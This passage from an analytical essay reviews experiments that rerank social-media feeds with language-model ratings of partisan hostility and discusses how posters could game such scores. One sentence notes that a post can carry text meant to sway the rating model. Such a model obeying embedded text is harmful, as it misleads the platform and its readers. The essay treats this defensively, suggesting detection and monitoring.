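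Jia and colleagues say they used this correction, but their p-values for the individual pairs appear to be uncorrected. For demotion, the difference of 4.97 is 2.36 times its standard error of 2.11, which gives an uncorrected p-value of about .019, and the paper reports .02. The published p-values for the other pairs also match the uncorrected values.

The number of comparisons the correction should cover is debatable. The researchers had predicted that each of their three feeds would beat both the engagement feed and the chronological feed, which makes six comparisons. A lenient critic might count only the three against the engagement feed.

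| Compared with the engagement feed | Uncorrected | Corrected for 3 | Corrected for 6 | Corrected for 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demotion | .019 | .056 | .11 | .39 |
| Replacement | .035 | .10 | .21 | .73 |

Neither feed's effect is significant after any of these corrections. Only two of the 21 differences between groups remain significant after the full correction: the group that saw no feed was less hostile than the groups that saw the engagement feed and the balanced feed. A separate test found that the seven groups differed overall (p = .01), but it included the no-feed group, so it provides little evidence about demotion in particular.

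The most likely effect of demotion was still about 5 points, but the experiment was too small to establish it. The results therefore left open whether demotion worked, which made the replication an important test.

### The replication with GPT-4's ratings

In June 2023, Jia and colleagues recruited 558 new participants and compared the engagement feed with two feeds that demoted posts, one using the coders' ratings and the other using GPT-4's. Average animosity was 74.8 with the engagement feed, 69.0 with the coders' ratings (d = .27) and 69.3 with GPT-4's (d = .25). This time the published p-values (.02 and .036) look corrected, assuming the groups were about equal in size.

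When the two experiments are combined, the estimated reduction from demotion by human ratings is about 5.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2.4 to 8.4. This result would remain significant even after correction for 21 comparisons, so the reduction is probably real in this setting. GPT-4's errors didn't noticeably weaken it.

The replication repeated much of the first experiment's design, including the website, participant pool and posts, which were about five months old by then. It left out the chronological feed, so it could not test whether using the ratings has any effect that sorting by date does not.

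Jia and colleagues attribute the effect in both experiments to weak partisans. But for demotion in the first experiment, the effect was .29 among weak partisans and .22 among strong ones, a small difference. Only the larger effect was statistically significant, which doesn't show that the two groups responded differently. The explanation is still plausible, because the effect was also larger among weak partisans in the other comparisons, in most cases by a wider margin. The researchers had not planned these analyses in advance.

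### Less and more hostility on X

Piccardi and colleagues ran their experiment on X between July and August 2024 and published it in *Science* in 2025. They recruited people who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose "For You" feeds were at least 5% political. Participants agreed to use X every day, and only in a web browser, where an extension could reorder the feed.

The study consisted of two experiments, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 participants, the extension demoted posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA). In the other, with 529, it added more of them. Everyone had an unchanged feed for three days, then seven days with or without the treatment. Participants rated their feelings in short surveys inside the feed and in a longer one the day after the experiment ended.

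| Outcome | Effect of less AAPA | Effect of more AAPA |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All the outcomes in the table use a scale from 0 to 100. The confidence intervals for warmth after the experiment almost reach zero, at 0.15 to 4.06 for less AAPA and −4.79 to −0.17 for more. But chance would be unlikely to produce shifts in opposite directions in the two experiments. The two shifts average about 2.3 degrees in size, with a confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 3.8.

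Participants don't seem to have guessed what the researchers wanted to hear. About 74% said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed changes the researchers hadn't made. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

The two effects were about the same size, although the feeds changed by very different amounts. Participants in the first experiment saw 91% fewer AAPA posts than their control group, while those in the second saw only 23% more. The effects may have been similar because the added posts matched each participant's own politics, and so would mostly have attacked the other party, whereas the demoted posts came from both sides. If attacks on opponents make people colder towards them, adding a few well-matched posts could have as much effect as removing many mixed ones. The confidence intervals are also wide enough that the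 true effects could differ considerably.

The effects on anger and sadness had disappeared by the time of the survey after the experiment. That survey asked about emotions over the previous week, so it may also have been less sensitive than a question in the middle of a feed. The effect on feelings towards the other party lasted at least until the next day, but Piccardi and colleagues did not follow participants for longer.

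### What the experiment on X says about engagement

In their 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues reported no significant change in how often people used X, how long they stayed, or how often they liked, reposted or replied to posts. The preprint gives these figures, which the version in *Science* supersedes wherever the two differ:

| Measure | Control, first experiment | Less AAPA | Control, second experiment | More AAPA |
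|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per day | 1.53 | 1.49 | 1.65 | 1.53 |
| Posts liked | 4.96% | 4.15% | 4.48% | 5.46% |
| Posts reshared | 0.74% | 0.46% | 0.52% | 1.07% |

Likes were 16% lower with less AAPA and 22% higher with more, and reshares followed the same pattern. A few hundred people per group are too few to distinguish such differences from chance, but a platform would care a great deal about losing 16% of its likes. The results are therefore compatible with either no loss of engagement or a substantial one. Piccardi and colleagues say that the differences are in the expected direction and that a larger study might detect them.

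In an exploratory analysis, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but AAPA posts got no more than moderate political ones. If that holds generally, a platform could replace hostile political posts with calmer ones and lose little engagement, though it would lose more if it cut political content altogether.

### Five rankers on three platforms

Stray and colleagues ran the Prosocial Ranking Challenge during and after the 2024 presidential election. Their final sample had 9,386 people, with 2,729 in a control group and 1,312 to 1,444 assigned to each of five rankers. Three of these, "Uprank Bridging", "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" and "Diverse Approval", identify posts that could appeal across party lines. "Challenging Stereotypes" replaces political posts with ones that contradict common beliefs about the parties, such as a post by a Democrat who opposes reparations for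 slavery. "Add News" inserts stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings.

The researchers surveyed participants when they joined, just before the election, and in January 2025. Data collection lasted about six months, but each ranker had run for only three to four months by the final survey.

The main outcome was an index of affective polarization that combined the feeling thermometer with questions about having friends in each party. Across all five rankers, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The table gives the effect of each ranker, with an asterisk for results significant at the 5% level. The last three columns show the change in minutes per day.

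| Ranker | Polarization (SD) | Quality of experience (SD) | Facebook | X | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

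All five estimates for polarization are negative, which makes a fluke less likely, but the differences between rankers are small compared with their margins of error. Adding a penalty for toxic posts seems to have helped, since "Uprank Bridging" had a significant effect only in the version with the penalty, though Stray and colleagues caution that the two versions did not differ significantly. "Diverse Approval", the ranker closest to the idea of approval across party lines, had the smallest estimated effect.

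Stray and colleagues also report that the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. This change was not significant at the usual threshold (p is about .06), although the change in the full index was. Participants became slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, in about equal measure, though neither change was significant separately. If the thermometer answers followed that pattern, warmth towards the other party rose by only about 0.7 degrees. A platform that wants goodwill between parties should count only that increase as progress.

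The rankers had no significant effect on support for partisan violence, empathy with the other party, well-being or knowledge of the news. For support for violence, the 95% confidence interval runs from a decrease of about 0.015 standard deviations to an increase of about 0.055, which rules out all but a tiny average reduction. Even the "Add News" ranker did not improve knowledge of the news. Among participants who weren't Democrats, knowledge fell by 0.15 standard deviations across all the rankers, but this was one of many subgroup results and needs replication.

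Stray and colleagues report that general social trust improved by 1.7 points out of 100. Higher numbers on the survey question meant that people thought "you can't be too careful", so the result is an improvement only if the team reversed the answers before analysing them.

### Worse experiences and mixed effects on use

The index of user experience measured whether people said they had recently felt a meaningful connection, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen content they considered bad for the world. It fell by 0.038 standard deviations across the five rankers, indicating worse experiences. The evidence for this decline is stronger than the evidence for lower polarization, because only the decline would have remained statistically significant if the researchers had corrected for all ten preregistered outcomes. That correction may be too strict for polarization, which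 four of the five rankers were designed to reduce, but the harm to user experience deserves at least as much attention as the reduction in polarization.

"Challenging Stereotypes" and "Add News" accounted for most of the decline in experience. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, that people may dislike seeing their beliefs contradicted, and that the rankers may have removed posts people valued. "Add News" removed nothing, so the last explanation cannot apply to it directly, though its stories did push other posts further down. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" reduced polarization by a similar amount without a significant decline in experience, so it looks like the better choice on these results.

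Most of the rankers reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Reddit but increased the time they spent on X. Stray and colleagues take the increase as evidence that X's own ranking doesn't maximize even the time people spend there, so a platform might improve both its business and its effect on society. The increase is surprising enough to need replication. The extension measured use only in desktop browsers, so people may have shifted some of their use from their phones to their computers.

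The changes in time spent are small in minutes, but few companies would consider them minor as a share of use. Participants averaged about 5.5 minutes a day on Facebook and 3 on X, including days when they didn't visit. "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" therefore raised time on X by about 16%, and "Diverse Approval" cut it by about 17%.

The headline figures for platform use also need checking, because they probably describe two rankers instead of five. Stray and colleagues report that the five rankers together increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day and reduced time on Facebook by 0.37. Their results for the two "Uprank Bridging" rankers alone are almost identical to the five-ranker results for all three platforms and for total engagement. A simple average of the five rankers gives an increase of only about 0.13 minutes on X and a decrease of about 0.29 on Facebook.

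### Experiments that found no change in polarization

During the 2020 presidential election, academics including Andrew Guess and Brendan Nyhan worked with Meta on a series of experiments on Facebook and Instagram. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one, reduced the number of reshared posts, demoted posts from politically like-minded sources, and removed political ads. Stray and colleagues describe the results as robust null effects on polarization and other political attitudes.

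Gauthier and colleagues compared algorithmic and chronological feeds on X and also found no change in affective polarization. Stray and colleagues describe that study's results for political opinions as mixed. A feed may therefore affect people's views on particular issues without changing how they feel about the other party's supporters, and a study that relied on the feeling thermometer would miss this effect.

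These experiments weaken the PolitiFeed finding that chronological order reduced animosity as much as demotion did. On real platforms, chronological order had no detectable effect. Demotion did have an effect when tested on X, but it was less than half the size of its effect on the mock site. A platform should therefore not expect effects measured on a prepared feed to be as large on a real one.

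### Why the results differ

Switching to a chronological feed changes how much hostile content people see only indirectly. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, the share of political posts that were hostile to the other side was only about a sixth lower in the chronological feed than in the algorithmic one. Piccardi and colleagues cut exposure to AAPA by more than 90%, so they had a much better chance of detecting an effect.

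Every post on PolitiFeed was political. On X, about 32% of posts were political among the participants of Piccardi and colleagues, who used a broad definition, recruited during a campaign and excluded people with hardly any politics in their feeds. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate of 2% for Facebook. At the median of 94 posts a day, a user of X would have seen about ten posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity (AAPA), and demotion would have removed nine of them. On a feed of the same length with 2% political posts, and the same share of those being AAPA, the user would see fewer than one a day, so even perfect demotion could have little effect.

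A ranking that a platform applied everywhere might have a larger effect than the Prosocial Ranking Challenge found, because the experiment reached only part of people's use. Stray and colleagues' participants spent less than ten minutes a day on all three platforms in a desktop browser, while Piccardi and colleagues' participants had X open for an average of 44 minutes a day. The extension Stray and colleagues used could not change what people saw on their phones, and it reordered only the first batch of posts in each visit.

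Participants on PolitiFeed answered the questionnaire right after viewing the feed, when any irritation was still fresh. On X, the effect of demotion on warmth was 3.2 degrees when measured inside the feed and 2.1 degrees the day after the experiment, though the margins of error overlap. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they may have changed immediate reactions rather than long-held attitudes. They argue that this could still be useful because people who are less angry while they read may treat opponents better in the replies, but none of the three experiments tested that.

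The results give little reason to think that small effects add up over time. The experiment by Stray and colleagues lasted longest and found some of the smallest effects, although its rankers and participants differed from those in the other studies. Stray and colleagues say that users generally adjust to a new ranking within about three months, so they believe they measured the effect after users had adjusted. If so, the benefit might last as long as the platform kept the ranking, but it wouldn't necessarily grow.

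Who took part in the studies and who ran them are also reasons for caution. Only 3.7% of the people who completed Stray and colleagues' screening survey ended up in the sample, and only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants answered the final questionnaire. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it should not have biased the comparison between them, but people willing to keep a research extension for months may not react like everyone else. The three teams also share members. Jia was a lead author of the X study, and Michael Bernstein worked on all three studies. A replication by researchers with no stake in the method would be especially valuable.

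### Whether two degrees equals three years of polarization

Piccardi and colleagues say their effects are equivalent to about three years of change in affective polarization. Americans have become steadily colder towards the other party over several decades, and at about 0.7 degrees a year, a change of 2.11 degrees takes about three years. Stray and colleagues make a similar comparison using a rate of 0.6 degrees a year, so their effect of 1.5 degrees equals two and a half years of change.

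The arithmetic is right, but it makes the effects sound larger than they are, because the historical trend is so slow that almost any measurable effect equals several years of it. Stray and colleagues cite a recent review in which attempts to reduce polarization, mostly one-off exercises, produced an average change of 5.4 degrees. By the same calculation, a single exercise would undo eight or nine years of polarization. But a short video does not return the country to the politics of a decade ago, even for two weeks, and the follow-up to the megastudy showed that such effects fade quickly.

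The comparison also equates a temporary difference between two groups with a lasting change in a whole population. The long-term trend has many causes and has continued through changes of government, technology and generation. Piccardi and colleagues measured feelings one day after a week of treatment, among regular users of a single platform. A thermometer reading similar to that of three years earlier also doesn't mean that other conditions from that time have returned, such as the level of trust between the parties in Congress.

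The confidence interval for the effect runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, which at 0.7 degrees a year is equivalent to anything from about 11 weeks to nearly six years of change. The two studies also measured different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked about warmth towards the other party, while Stray and colleagues used the gap in warmth between the two parties, which also shrinks when people cool towards their own side.

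In the first PolitiFeed experiment, individual ratings of the other party had a standard deviation of about 22 degrees. If ratings on X varied by a similar amount, an effect of 2.11 degrees is about 0.1 standard deviations, which is small and less than half the effect Jia and colleagues found. Small effects can still matter when a platform can apply them to millions of people at low cost and keep them in place. The experiment on X supports the claim that less hostile feeds make people slightly warmer towards the other party while they use them, but not that a platform could reverse three years of polarization in a week.

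## What happens when posters and platforms optimise for the score

In the experiments on PolitiFeed and X, posters had no reason to care how a language model would rate their posts. They would have a reason if a platform ranked everyone's feed by those ratings. The platform would also score far more posts and select among them more strictly. A score that matched human coders' ratings in a study can therefore fail in use, even if the model and the codebook stay the same.

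Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now usually quote Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen. Selecting by a measure also selects for its errors (regressional), and strict selection can lead to cases where the measure no longer works (extremal). The organisation's own intervention can break the link between measure and goal (causal), and other people can adapt to the measure for their own purposes (adversarial).

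### Picking the top posts from a noisy score

Suppose a platform scores posts for how constructive they are. The true values follow a bell curve with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The model's errors follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and the same standard deviation. The score then correlates with the true value at 0.71, close to the 0.75 that Jia and colleagues found between GPT-4's totals and the human coders'. The table shows what happens as the platform selects posts more strictly.

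| Posts selected | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 50 | 50 |
| Top half | 61 | 56 |
| Top 10% | 75 | 62 |
| Top 2% | 84 | 67 |
| Top 0.1% | 98 | 74 |

Posts that the model overrates are more likely to reach the top, so about half of the apparent improvement in each row is error. If X used this score to choose 30 posts from its roughly 1,700 candidates, it would take about the top 2%, where the average post is 17 points worse than the model rates it.

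*Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of artificial agents, calls this the easiest form of the problem to beat, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. Here the platform would halve each score's distance from 50, so that a score of 84 became 67. This corrects the estimates but leaves the posts in the same order. The order changes only if the platform knows that some posts, such as satire, have larger errors and moves their scores further towards the average.

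Stricter selection on an imperfect score can still find better posts, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. Suppose that among 1,000 posts, the model misreads ten hostile ones so badly that they get the ten highest scores. They make up a tenth of the top 100, half of the top 20 and all of the top 10, so the feed gets worse as the platform becomes more selective. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call this a strong Goodhart's law, in contrast to a weak one, where further optimisation is merely useless.

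A normal validation test could easily miss such errors. If 1% of posts cause them, a random test set of 200 posts has about a 13% chance of containing none of these posts, and one or two would barely affect average agreement.

### Posts unlike those in the test

Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Someone who had checked the gauge only in ordinary weather would trust it in a hurricane.

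The codebook for anti-democratic attitudes could fail in a similar way. Jia and colleagues tested it on Facebook posts from political pages, where tone was a reasonable guide to partisan hostility. But if a platform demotes angry posts, most of the political posts near the top will be calm, and tone won't distinguish a budget proposal from a proposal to ignore an election result. The test set contained too few calm posts like the latter to show how the score would perform on them. According to *Embedded Agency*, such failures are hard to anticipate because the change can be sudden, as it might be after a disputed election.

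A platform can also improve its scores without getting closer to its goal. Suppose it offers every author an automatic rewrite that removes insults. Average ratings would improve, but authors would think no better of their opponents, and readers might not either. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal failure, because the platform has changed the measure directly instead of changing what it is meant to track.

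### How people who post adapt

The hospital post, which scored 20 out of 24, called the Blue Party "crooks" who would "NEVER stop lying". The poster could instead write: "The Blue Party closed our hospital and has told us the opposite ever since. Senators thinking of an agreement with it should remember that." This version makes the same accusation and gives the same advice without the insults and capital letters, and would score about 12 under the codebook.

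The yes-or-no method that Piccardi and colleagues used on X is less sensitive to tone, but the original post met exactly four factors, the threshold, so its author could get below it by changing one answer. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) describes this behaviour in an economic model of content quality, in which able creators do just enough to meet a platform's minimum standard and less able ones drop out. If a civic threshold had the same effect, professional campaigners would learn to stay just under it, while some ordinary users might stop posting about politics.

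Authors can also move a message to a part of the post that the model doesn't read, such as an image. Because a language model reads what the author writes, a post can include text meant to influence the model's rating rather than inform readers. A platform can try to keep the post separate from the model's instructions and look for such text, but some attempts may still succeed.

Someone who doesn't know how the score works can still exploit it by trial and error. Margolin and Wang (2025), in *Creating a Cost to Spread Misinformation on Social Media*, call it "propagation hunting" when users produce many messages to find the few that spread. If a model misses 5% of hostile posts and its errors are independent, someone who posts 20 versions of an attack has a 64% chance that at least one gets through.

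How much effort people put into raising their score should depend on how much they gain and how hard it is. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, model two producers who compete for one user's attention and can manipulate the signals that a platform uses. The producers put most effort into signals that have a large weight and are easy to manipulate. In the model, both make the same effort, so the manipulation cancels out and the user sees the better item as often as they would without it. That result depends on manipulation being equally hard for both producers. A party with staff who test different wordings can adapt more easily than the tenants' group calling people to a march, so their efforts would not cancel out.

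Reasonable evidence suggests that people respond to what platforms reward. European political parties told Facebook that its 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards more negative messages. *From Likes to Trusts* (Ceylan and Wood, 2026) cites research in which teenagers and young adults often delete posts that don't get enough positive reactions. In The Wayfinder's *The Algorithm Is Your Asshole Boyfriend*, a writer on disinformation describes learning video editing, testing AI-written opening lines and dropping everything to film reaction videos because platforms seemed to favour them. The writer refused to use clickbait or post unsupported claims, so some people adapt only up to a point. None of this evidence comes from a platform that ranked by a civic score.

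### When condemnation counts as the offence

Some posters will lose reach without having done anything the platform wants to discourage. To criticise or report a threat, people often have to repeat it. In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models can distinguish repeating a harmful statement to challenge it from making one. They paired harmful statements with replies that challenged them, often in some of the same words. GPT-4 classified 8.9% of the replies to hate speech as hate speech, and 10.2% of the replies to misinformation as misinformation. It also missed 20% of the real hate speech.

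These rates can do more damage when condemnations outnumber offences. Suppose that after an election, 100 posts call on officials to reject the result and 1,000 posts quote those calls to condemn them. If GPT-4 performed as it did on hate speech, the platform would demote 80 of the calls and 89 of the condemnations. News organisations might then learn to describe threats vaguely, and voters would know less about who made them.

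GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8% of replies when it had mistaken a quotation for the author's own words, compared with 4.5% when it had not. Gligorić and colleagues reduced the errors with prompts that explained the difference between quoting a statement and making it, and newer models may also do better. But if condemnation is exempt, hostile posters can imitate it by repeating a slogan in full and adding a few words of disapproval.

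### Bias or accuracy when one party's posts are demoted more

Suppose politicians in one party break democratic norms more often than those in the other. A model catches 80% of the posts that break norms and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, whichever party they come from. With invented figures for 1,000 posts from each party, the results would be:

| | Red Party | Blue Party |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that break norms | 60 | 20 |
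| Norm-breaking posts demoted | 48 | 16 |
| Other posts demoted | 47 | 49 |
| Total demoted | 95 | 65 |

The Red Party could complain that the platform demotes nearly 50% more of its posts than of the Blue Party's, and the Blue Party that three-quarters of its demoted posts broke no norm, compared with about half of the Red Party's. Both complaints are correct even though the model treats the parties identically. To demote equal numbers, the platform would have to be stricter with the Blue Party or more lenient with the Red Party, and so treat identical posts differently.

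Real platforms have faced a similar dispute over misinformation. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, analysed 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* reports that Twitter was 4.4 times as likely to suspend supporters of Donald Trump as supporters of Joe Biden. Trump's supporters had also shared more links to untrustworthy sites, even by the ratings of an all-Republican panel. The magazine Reason used the study to question JD Vance's claim that political bias explained such gaps.

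Cross-party ratings don't remove the gap either. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, found that X's Community Notes flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, although Republicans were not meaningfully overrepresented among X users. Renault and colleagues conclude that political bias cannot explain the difference, because the raters came from both sides. This is a strong reply to the charge that partisan fact-checkers made the decisions, but volunteers still choose which posts to write notes about, and they may check one side's posts more closely.

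People who call an uneven result accurate argue that a rule should treat the same act the same way. Requiring equal totals would also reward a party for breaking more norms, because the platform would have to tolerate more of its violations. Critics can accept that argument and still object to the choice of norms, since the megastudy's measures of undemocratic practices and of violence pointed to different parties. They also have a point that losing reach during a campaign puts a party at a disadvantage, whatever the reason.

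The misinformation studies provide only indirect evidence about a civic score. Mosleh and colleagues show that neutral rules could produce unequal suspensions, but they don't show that Twitter's rules were neutral. The imbalance between the parties could also reverse, because in the model in *How media competition fuels the spread of misinformation*, the side that starts out less popular is more likely to resort to misinformation. A platform should therefore publish error rates for each party alongside the totals.

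### Effects that a browser extension cannot detect

Piccardi and colleagues changed what 1,256 people saw on X. This group was too small for any poster to notice the lost views, so posters had no reason to write differently. The experiment could measure how readers respond to a different selection of posts, but not how the posts would change if everyone's feed worked that way.

Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that research on feeds has paid too little attention to how ranking changes what people post. His November 2026 commentary describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages, people who post learn what spreads, and the supply of information available to everyone gradually changes. He points out that the null results from Facebook and Instagram in 2020 and the shift towards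 more conservative opinions that Gauthier and colleagues found on X both concern how a feed affects the person reading it. Even if feeds hardly affected their readers, years of the same rewards could still change what politicians and news outlets write.

The argument explains how a ranking could have small effects on readers but serious effects on the supply of posts, though it doesn't establish how large the effects on supply are. To measure them, researchers would have to compare what people post under different rankings.

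Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, which could show whether people write differently after seeing a different feed. But the participants' posts still went to readers whose feeds had not changed, so the rewards for writing them stayed almost the same.

A platform's usual A/B test has the same weakness. If a new ranking applies to 1% of readers, an author with a typical audience loses at most about 1% of their reach. *Feedback Shaping* (2021), which describes a live ranking system designed to encourage people to post, notes that measuring effects on creators requires a special kind of experiment. A platform could randomly choose authors, apply the civic score to their posts for all readers, and compare their writing with other authors' writing a few months later. But authors copy one another, so randomly assigning whole regions or communities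 might work better.

### Whether adaptation could increase the benefit

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide ranking to reduce polarization more than their extension did, partly because it would change creators' incentives. If posters lose readers by being hostile, some will become less hostile, and people who never joined an experiment will see the difference. A politician who adopts a calmer style for social media may also use it in speeches and interviews.

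Some research supports the optimistic view. In experiments by Ceylan and Wood, users could reward posts with a "Trust" button as well as a like. People who received this feedback later shared more accurate content, even when it was less interesting. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in a theoretical model, where creators improve their work if the platform punishes low quality in its later recommendations. The European parties' complaint to Facebook also supports this view, because parties that became more negative to gain reach might become less negative if that gained them reach instead.

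Whether this happens depends largely on whether it is easier to write a better post or disguise a bad one. An author can easily satisfy a score based on insults by deleting a few words. Approval from members of both parties is harder to get by rewording alone, though a group can organise accounts to manipulate the ratings. Even the reworded hospital post may be an improvement, because opponents might find it easier to answer than the original. It meets the goal of more civil language, but if the platform's goal is warmer feelings between the parties, someone still has to test how readers respond to the polite version.

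### Watching for failure after launch

A falling average score could mean that posts have become less hostile or that authors have learned to satisfy the model. Some patterns would suggest the second explanation:

| Warning sign | What may be happening |
|---|---|
| Scores improve but people's answers to surveys don't | The score no longer tracks the outcome |
| Many more posts fall just below the threshold | Authors have learned where it is |
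| Human raters and the model disagree more about top-ranked posts | Highly ranked posts increasingly exploit its errors |
| The same accounts post many slight variations | They are searching for a version that passes |
| More political messages appear in images | Authors are avoiding the text the model reads |

The most direct check is to collect fresh human labels every month from raters who don't see the model's score. Errors gather near the top of the feed and around the threshold, so the platform should sample those places separately rather than rely on a random sample alone. Some disagreement between raters and the model at the top is normal, as the noisy example showed, so the warning sign is a gap that grows over time.

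Surveys can test whether the score is still related to the intended outcome. Stray and colleagues put one question a week into participants' feeds, chosen at random from five. A platform could do the same, keeping a randomly chosen group on the old ranking for comparison. It must not train the ranking on the answers, or they would become another target and no longer be an independent check. A simple comparison would also need around 17,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations, about what Stray and colleagues found.

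Audits by party and dialect should compare how often the model wrongly demotes each group's posts and how often it misses hostile ones. Auditors need current posts, because new slang and slogans will not appear in the original test set. They also need enough posts from small communities to estimate each community's error rates separately.

Using several measures makes manipulating any one of them less rewarding. A platform could combine a model's rating with approval from both parties and users' answers about particular posts. Milli, Pierson and Garg show how to weight such signals when nobody is manipulating them. Each signal's weight is its faithfulness, meaning how well it reflects value, divided by the variance of its errors. A signal with a faithfulness of 3 and a variance of 6 gets a weight of 0.5, while one with a faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 2. When they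 applied the approach to about 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook, the resulting weights also reduced misinformation, which they had not targeted. With a weighted sum, though, a poster who manipulates one signal can still make up for poor results on the others. Requiring a minimum on each signal would prevent that, but would exclude more good posts by mistake.

The codebook needs regular revision as language and tactics change. A platform can make revisions easier to check by keeping an archive of human-rated posts and scoring it with both the old and new codebooks. The comparison would show how much of a change in average scores comes from the new rules rather than from changes in what people post.

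## Who chooses the values and sets the weights

A platform that ranks by a civic score must choose the codebook's wording, the threshold for demotion and the size of the penalty, and revisit all three as posters adapt. These choices affect what millions of people read about politics, including people who would have chosen differently. Whoever chooses the value therefore needs a defensible claim to make that choice, even if the platform measures the value well.

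### Whether an explicit value gives someone too much power

Michelle Lam, who co-led the PolitiFeed study, told Stanford HAI that social media "already embeds values, but they're often defined implicitly". Newest-first order favours people who post often, and engagement ranking favours people who provoke replies. X also gives paying subscribers' replies more visibility, with a bigger boost for more expensive subscriptions, according to a European Commission finding quoted in Fabbri (2026), *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*. Bernstein and colleagues therefore want platforms to state their values openly, so that people can criticise and change them.

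No feed is neutral, but that doesn't make every kind of influence equally acceptable. Engagement ranking at least responds to what each user does, however badly it interprets those actions. A civic objective applies one group's idea of the public good to everyone, and whoever takes control of it can use it just as effectively. A government that saw the tenants' lawful march as a threat to order could press a platform to count "encouraging unrest" as an undemocratic practice. The platform would then rank the post lower without deleting it, and the tenants might never learn why so few people came. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues acknowledge that their method could let companies or governments force values on a population.

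Defenders of explicit values can reply that companies already have the power to influence politics through ranking. European parties said that Facebook's 2018 ranking change pushed them towards attacks, and voters had no say in that change. An owner who wanted to help one party could hide a small bias more easily among X's sixty or so predictions than in a published codebook, where anyone could swap the party names and check whether the results changed.

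This is a good argument for publication, but a company can adopt a civic objective without publishing it. If X kept a civic score among the Grok systems it left out of its August 2026 code release, outsiders could not check the score. A secret civic score would in one respect be worse than a secret engagement formula, because its owner would have a tool designed to change political attitudes.

### Four possible decision-makers

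| Who decides | Procedure | Main strength | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Executives approve changes after A/B tests | Can change the whole system | Commercial goals usually win |
| Individual user | Sliders, written requests or a choice of feeds | Each person consents to their own feed | Nobody has to consider the effect on others |
| Community or third party | Members or subscribers adopt a shared ranking | People can compare rankings and leave | Like-minded people may sort themselves into separate feeds |
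| Public body | A law, regulator or citizens' assembly sets rules | Can act for everyone, including non-users | Gives the state influence over political speech |

Only **the platform** can score every post at publication, change how the system gathers candidates and run the long A/B tests that a civic penalty needs. But Jahanbakhsh and colleagues note that companies often choose which changes to launch based on engagement, as Facebook did when it dropped its "bad for the world" ranking. A company's leaders can also drop a civic policy at any time.

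**The individual user.** Letting users choose the values and weights themselves is the most direct answer to the objection that ranking imposes values on them. It also accommodates differences between users that a central rule can't. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues cite research in which some users wanted to avoid unreliable posts, while others wanted to know what misinformation their relatives were seeing so they could talk to them about it.

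Large platforms have begun to give users more control over their feeds, though mostly over topics. *How to train your algorithm* (Leech, 2026) describes an Instagram feature, launched in the United States in December 2025, that lists the topics a user's video feed favours and lets the user edit the list. Threads, another Meta app, was testing a feature that adjusts a user's feed when they publish a request beginning "dear algo". The change is temporary, and other people can see and copy requests from public profiles.

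Neither tool offers a setting for civic values. A user could write "dear algo, show me politics without the insults", a condition that 19 separate sliders can't express. But Meta's software would determine what counts as an insult, and the user would have to repeat the request when it expired.

**Communities and third parties.** On Mastodon, a network of independently run servers, people can join a server whose rules they like. Bluesky lets people subscribe to feeds that others have built, and tools such as Skyfeed and Graze help users build their own. A university could therefore publish a codebook, run a feed based on it and let anyone subscribe. Researchers have also proposed community juries, in which small groups of users make decisions that a company would otherwise make.

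Competition gives these providers a reason to explain themselves, because dissatisfied users can leave. It also lets people who enjoy partisan attacks subscribe to a feed full of them. A like-minded community would struggle to run bridging-based ranking, because the method relies on shared approval from people who usually disagree, and the community lacks such people.

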